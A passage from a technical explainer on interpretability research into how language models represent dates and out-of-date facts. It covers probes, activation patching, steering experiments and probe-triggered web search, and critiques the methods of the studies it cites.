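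It isn't yet clear whether the drift probes use this signal. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in both studies, but van Adrichem and colleagues tested the base version and Elbadry and colleagues tested the fine-tuned one. In OLMo2, however, the implicit present changed little during fine-tuning.

Elbadry and colleagues restricted their main results to questions about years after the cutoff year. This weakens the explanation that the signal only separates the past from everything else. All of these years should lie at or beyond the model's present, so such a signal would be the same for every question and give an AUROC of 0.5.

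But as noted earlier, later years still allow more time for a change. To see how much this distance could contribute, take the invented rate of 0.5 changes a year for football coaches. The chance that a coach has changed is 39% after one year, 63% after two, 78% after three and 86% after four. With equally many questions about each year, a detector that simply gives later years higher scores would have these AUROCs:

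| Years after the cutoff | AUROC from distance alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.62 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.68 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.72 |

The drift probes' restricted scores are well above these figures, so distance at this rate would not be enough to produce them by itself. A probe that also used mutability would score higher. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested only whether the direction in OLMo2 separates past years from present and future ones, so it is unknown whether the direction encodes distance at all. A probe on a single model wouldn't need the direction to encode distance, since it can learn from its labels that 2026 is later than 2024.

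### Separating the implicit present from stale facts

Comparing facts of the same kind in the same year, as suggested earlier, would also test this explanation. The implicit present is the same for every question in such a group, so an AUROC above 0.5 would mean that it isn't the whole explanation.

A more direct test would change one thing inside the model at a time and keep the drift probe fixed. Van Adrichem and colleagues have already done part of this. They edited OLMo2-1B's weights to move its implicit present, which landed within six years of the target for all eight targets they tried, while the model's stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Researchers could train a drift probe on the original model, move the implicit present to 2029, and rescore the same questions about 2024 and 2025.

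They could also fine-tune copies of the model on statements without any dates. One copy would learn the new office-holders for a random half of the changed facts. Another would read the old holders' names again for the same facts, as a control for recent exposure. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the drift scores:

| Change to the model | If the probe uses the implicit present | If it uses learning recency | If it uses what the model has learned about each fact |
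|---|---|---|---|
| Move the implicit present to 2029 | Scores fall for all the facts | No change | No change |
| Train on the old holders again | No change | Scores shift for the facts in the training text | No change |
| Train on the new holders | No change | Scores shift by about the same amount | Scores fall for the facts in the training text |

A probe can use several signals at once, so the results could be a mixture. Researchers would also need to check that the weight edit had not damaged the model's recall of office-holders, and that the probe still worked on facts outside the fine-tuning text. If both checks passed and the scores fell for Pennsylvania but not for an equally familiar state, that would be good evidence that the probe responds to something the model has learned about that particular office.

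## Interventions: whether models use the signal

Even if a drift probe responded to something a model had learned about a particular office, the model might not use that information when it answers. In the first version of their study, Elbadry and colleagues used three methods to find out:

- **Activation patching** copies the vector at one layer and one token from one run of the model into another run. If the answer moves towards the first run's answer, that vector carried information the model uses.
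- **Direct logit attribution** changes nothing. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a running total, researchers can divide a token's logit into the amounts that each layer added.
- **Steering** adds a direction to the activations, or removes one, and measures how the output changes.

### How the year reaches the answer

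For the patching experiment, Elbadry and colleagues made pairs of prompts that were identical except for the year, such as 2016 and 2024, and that had different answers. The model answered the "clean" prompt correctly. The researchers then copied vectors from the clean run into the other run, one layer and position at a time. If $g$ is the clean answer's logit minus the other answer's logit, the effect is

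$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{other}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{other}}}$$

For example, if $g$ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the other run and 1 after patching, recovery is $3/6 = 0.5$.

Patching the year itself gave a recovery of about 1 through the first half of the layers and less than 0.05 in the late layers. By then, the model had moved the information to other tokens. The table shows the highest recovery at two places the information could have moved to.

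| Model | Last token of the subject's name | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.01 | 0.86 |

The last column is less informative than it looks because all six of its peaks are at the model's final layer. That layer's output at that position becomes the next token, so patching there almost has to work. The middle column shows a real difference between models: the year's influence passes through the subject's name in Llama-2 and Mistral but bypasses it in the other four. Elbadry and colleagues attribute this to the models' chat formats, because the other four insert four to six tokens between the question and the answer. Running one model with both formats would test that explanation.

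In layers 6 to 15, Llama-2 combines the year with the subject's name. In layers 16 to 19, it selects among the office-holders it learned in training, and layers 29 to 31 then carry the result to the end of the prompt.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, had already found two of what they call "temporal heads" in the same range of layers in Llama-2. These are attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The researchers zeroed connections in the model and checked whether the correct answer became less likely. This identified the components that matter for dated facts, such as a footballer's team in 2004, and for timeless ones, such as the colour of a fruit's inside. The two temporal heads, in layers 15 and 18, appeared in nearly all the results for dated facts and in none for timeless ones.

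Switching off both heads lowered Llama-2's average score on dated facts from 29.7% to 25.6%, while its score on timeless facts barely changed (61.8% to 61.7%). The heads are therefore fairly specific to time, but the model keeps most of its ability to recall dated facts without them. In one example, adding the layer-18 head's output from prompts about 2009 changed the model's answer for the president of Russia that year from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, which is correct.

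The attention heads involved also vary between models and wordings. *How Far Is Too Far?*, a thesis on four small models, links the wordings "as of" a year and "X years ago" to different heads in Gemma-2-2B, but finds that a single head dominates for both in a Qwen2.5 model. It describes the processing as distributed across components.

These experiments show that models use the year to choose among the answers they have learned, but they do not test whether a model uses an estimate that its answer has expired. Elbadry and colleagues connect the two by arguing that the drift probe detects the outcome of the choice between holders, because it works best at layer 24 in Llama-2 and layer 29 in Llama-3.1, after that choice is made. But in Mistral it works best at layer 6, where by their account the model is only starting to combine the year with the subject. The probe might still detect the outcome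 at that layer, since it reads a token of the answer itself, but then it would be detecting the name rather than a trace of the competition between names.

### Layer contributions to stale and confabulated answers

Elbadry and colleagues next used direct logit attribution to compare stale-recall answers, which name someone who left office before the cutoff, with confabulated ones. They measured how much each layer's feed-forward network (the part that processes each token separately) added to the logit of the model's answer. Within each model, the average curves of these contributions by layer peaked at the same layer for both types of answer, and the correlation between the curves ranged from 0.815 to 0.997 across models. The researchers conclude that the model commits "identically" to stale and confabulated answers, and that this is why its confidence can't be used to tell them apart.

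A correlation compares the shapes of two curves but not their heights. If three layers add 1, 2 and 4 to one answer's logit and 2, 4 and 8 to another's, the correlation is 1 even though the second logit rises twice as much. Entropy was higher for confabulated answers, so the model's output probabilities were less concentrated for them than for the other type.

The comparison also lacks a baseline, because the first version doesn't report the same correlation for correct answers. If late layers contribute most to whichever name the model outputs, correct answers would have a similar curve. The result would then describe how the model produces names in general.

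### Removing the direction

Elbadry and colleagues computed their steering direction $\hat{d}$ from answers to questions about heads of government. They subtracted the average activation for correct answers from the average for stale-recall answers, then scaled the difference to length 1. They used this direction for steering instead of the weights of their trained probe, and removed each activation vector's component along it. The table shows how many answers changed.

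| Model | Stale-recall | Correct | Confabulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 37 | 4 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 10 of 237 (4%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 75 | 2 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 21 of 275 (8%) |
| Mistral-7B | 5 of 58 | 2 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 23 of 258 (9%) |

If models relied on this direction to give stale answers, removing it should have affected those answers most. Across the four models, removing it changed 12 of 270 stale-recall answers (4%) and 34 of 400 confabulated ones (9%). Models are least certain of their confabulated answers, so any small disturbance might change them. Removing random directions would show how many of these changes are specific to $\hat{d}$, but the first version reports no such control for its steering experiments.

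Llama-2's result of zero is clear evidence about $\hat{d}$ but weaker evidence about the signal that the drift probe detects. The paper reports that $\hat{d}$ is nearly perpendicular to the correctness and uncertainty probes, but it doesn't give the angle between $\hat{d}$ and the drift probe. Removing $\hat{d}$ may have left that signal mostly intact, because directions from class means and from trained probes differed a lot elsewhere in the same study.

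The researchers may also have removed the direction too late. They removed it at the probe's best layer, which is 24 in Llama-2, but their patching results indicate that the model has already selected a name by layer 19. The signal could have influenced that selection before they removed it. Removing the probe's own direction at every layer from 6 onwards would be a stronger test.

### Adding the direction

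Elbadry and colleagues then multiplied $\hat{d}$ by the average length of the activation vectors and added it to the activations. This is a large change. If $\hat{d}$ is perpendicular to an activation vector of average length, the addition makes that vector about 1.4 times as long and rotates it by 45 degrees. The logits for stale-recall answers changed as follows.

| Model | Stale answer | Current holder |
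|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −3.50 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.56 | +0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.74 | +0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −2.70 | +0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −6.51 | +4.04 |

In Llama-2, the current holder's logit gained 3.53 relative to the stale answer's, which multiplies the odds of the current holder over the stale answer by $e^{3.53} \approx 34$. Nearly all of this gain comes from a fall in the stale answer's logit, so any other name whose logit stayed the same would have gained almost as much. The paper reports these logits but not how often the model switched to the current holder.

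A large random change could also lower the stale answer's logit, because that logit starts as the highest of any token and most disturbances will tend to lower it. When the researchers subtracted the direction instead of adding it, the stale answer's logit also fell, so part of its fall in the table may come from the size of the change. The current holder's logit is better evidence, because it fell when they subtracted the direction and rose or stayed about the same when they added it. Elbadry and colleagues cite this difference as proof that the effect does not come from a random perturbation, but supporting that claim requires a comparison with random directions of the same length.

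The rise for the current holder is also hard to interpret. On these questions, that person took office after the model's cutoff, so the model should have no record of the appointment and the direction can't be bringing out stored knowledge of it. The direction could instead be boosting the names of people whom earlier text had linked to the office, such as a candidate in an upcoming election, or politicians' names in general. Measuring the same change for a comparable politician who never held the office could separate these explanations.

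### Competition between names

The steering effect isn't limited to stale answers. On questions the models had answered correctly, adding the direction lowered the correct answer's logit and raised those of past holders in three of five models. On confabulated answers, it lowered the invented name's logit and raised the current holder's in four of five. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the direction encodes "holder competition", the degree to which other names were active while the model chose its answer, and not staleness specifically.

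This is a reasonable reading of the results, and the thesis on temporal processing similarly finds that wrong answers to dated questions often reflect unstable competition between names the model learned in training. But the paper's title suggests a different conclusion. A model can have several competing names for an office that hasn't changed hands since the cutoff, or strongly favor one name for an office that has. Steering along this direction also wouldn't repair stale answers, because it weakens correct ones too.

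A model that used a staleness signal might not switch names, since it usually hasn't learned the new one. It would be more likely to decline or to add that its information may be out of date. Elbadry and colleagues limited answers to 25 tokens and measured the logits of names, so their experiments could have missed these responses. A better test would measure whether adding the drift probe's own direction makes the model hedge more often than adding a random direction of the same length.

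### Moving a model to another year

Steering can change a model's answer when the model has already learned the right one. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) report in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* that Llama-2-7B named Yoshihide Suga as the current prime minister of Japan, but named Fumio Kishida after they steered it towards 2022. Kishida had taken office before the model's training cutoff.

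To make a steering vector, they ran a year such as "2022" through the model and saved the activations at one layer. They then multiplied these by a constant and added them to the activations at the start of the question, at the same layer. Some versions did this at several layers, added context to the year or subtracted a vector for the word "recent". The table shows Llama-2-7B's F1 scores on questions about heads of government. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, averaged over the questions.

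| Target year | Question asks for the "current" holder | Question names the year | "Current" question with the best steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 18.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| 2015 | 28.9 | 53.2 | 55.7 |
| 2020 | 52.3 | 59.7 | 60.6 |

Naming the year in the question gives most of the improvement. Steering adds a little more, though the last column shows the best result from many settings, which inflates it slightly. The method was less successful on Qwen 2 and Gemma 2.

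Steering a single layer worked at early layers, roughly 4 to 14 in the 7-billion-parameter model, but had almost no effect at later ones. This fits the patching results, which show that by layer 19 information about the year has moved away from the year's own token and the model has selected a name.

A year vector can bring out an answer the model has already learned, as can the dates that Phan and Nguyen added to their questions about Vietnamese provinces. The vector can't supply an answer from after the training cutoff, and Govindan and colleagues tested only years that the training data covered.

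### Readable information that models don't use

A model can repeat an old answer while its activations contain the new one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Context Changes*, using facts that change within the prompt. A user might first ask for gluten-free meals and later switch to Mediterranean ones. When asked for the latest preference, models often gave an earlier one.

The researchers trained a linear probe on the final layer to identify the current value from 21 options. On questions where the model had answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, the average was 3.2% to 6.4%.

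An intervention then showed that the information could change the answer. At the last token of the prompt, it made selected attention heads attend more to the current value and less to the old ones. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 42% to 89%, and the model still got right every question it had answered correctly before. In this and four other models, the gain was larger than with random heads or random positions. A separate program had to identify the current value first, so the intervention tests the mechanism more than it provides a general repair.

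This case differs from drift because the prompt contains the new value, so the probe can recover the new answer itself. A drift probe can only indicate that the old answer may be out of date, and redirecting attention cannot produce a name that is in neither the prompt nor the weights.

A gap between a probe and a model's behaviour can also be smaller than it looks. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could recognise patient messages that described a medical hazard. A probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model flagged only 65 of 144 hazards. However, 132 of the hazards came from cases written by a physician, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. A detector that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of

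$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} + \frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

The probe may therefore succeed partly because of writing style, just as a drift probe can succeed partly because of the year in the question.

Basu and colleagues' steering results also show why random controls matter. In a second model, suppressing hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards, while suppressing random concepts corrected 26. In Qwen2.5-7B, strong steering along a direction separating detected from missed hazards did better, correcting 19 of 79 missed hazards and losing 4 of 65 correct detections.

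Llama-3.1-8B has a similar gap on questions that no one can answer, such as predictions about the future. On a set of 3,369 questions, a probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 97.4%, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. It also declined 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether a question had an answer. The two groups came from different sources, so differences in wording may have helped this probe as well. The experiment did not include steering, so it can't show whether strengthening the signal would make the model decline more often.

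### Triggering a search from outside the model

A drift signal could be useful even if the model doesn't use it. A separate program could read the probe's score and run a web search when it is high. The probe adds almost no computation, because it only takes one weighted sum of activations that the model has already computed.

The first version of the drift study reports no search experiment, so the closest published test concerns a different signal. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether a question needs a tool, such as search, and applies it to six sets of general-knowledge questions. On two of them, HotpotQA and Bamboogle, the system using this probe was more accurate than every prompting method tested and made 50% to 54% fewer searches. A probe trained on the paper's own benchmark had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80 on the six sets, so even a moderately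 accurate trigger can avoid many searches.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a trigger would catch stale answers. One of the six sets is TriviaQA, whose answer key is partly outdated. When the key matches the model's old answer, a search looks unnecessary.

Having an external program act on the signal in a model's activations also avoids relying on the model to do so. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains separate probes for whether a model needs a tool and whether it is about to call one. If the probes indicate that the model needs a search but is not about to run one, a program can run it instead.

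Earlier systems used other signals to trigger a search. *SeaKR* (2024) uses uncertainty in the model's internal states, which would miss many stale answers because uncertainty about them can be fairly low. *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) uses a separate linear classifier to identify time-sensitive questions and always searches when one requires knowledge. This would catch more stale answers, but it would also search when the answer hasn't changed, such as when a football coach is still in the job. A drift probe could improve on it by identifying which time-sensitive answers have probably changed.

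*Fast or Better?* (2025) points out that outsiders can't use methods that read internal states when a company keeps its model closed. The company could still run the probe itself.

The other obstacle is that a drift probe needs examples of facts that changed after the model's cutoff, and a new model has few of these because they accumulate slowly. At the invented rates used earlier, only 12% of coaches and 1% of owners would have changed three months after the cutoff. The probe would also have to score questions about years missing from its training set. A developer could try transferring a probe from an older model, but no one has tested whether drift probes still work on a new model.

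To measure the benefit, researchers could ask a model questions about years after its cutoff and let it use search on only a fifth of them. They would choose that fifth in three ways: with the drift probe, with a text-only forecast like Zhang and Choi's, and at random. They would then compare how many final answers were correct under each method.
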